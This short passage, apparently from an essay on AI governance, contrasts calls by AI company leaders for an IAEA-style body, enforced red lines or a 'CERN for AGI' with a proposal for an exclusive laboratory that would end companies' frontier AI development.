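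No government or leading AI company appears to have endorsed an exclusive laboratory. At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an international body modelled on the IAEA, and Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. Hassabis once said the world would eventually need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research. All these ideas would let the companies keep developing frontier AI, whereas the exclusive laboratory would require them to give up their main business.
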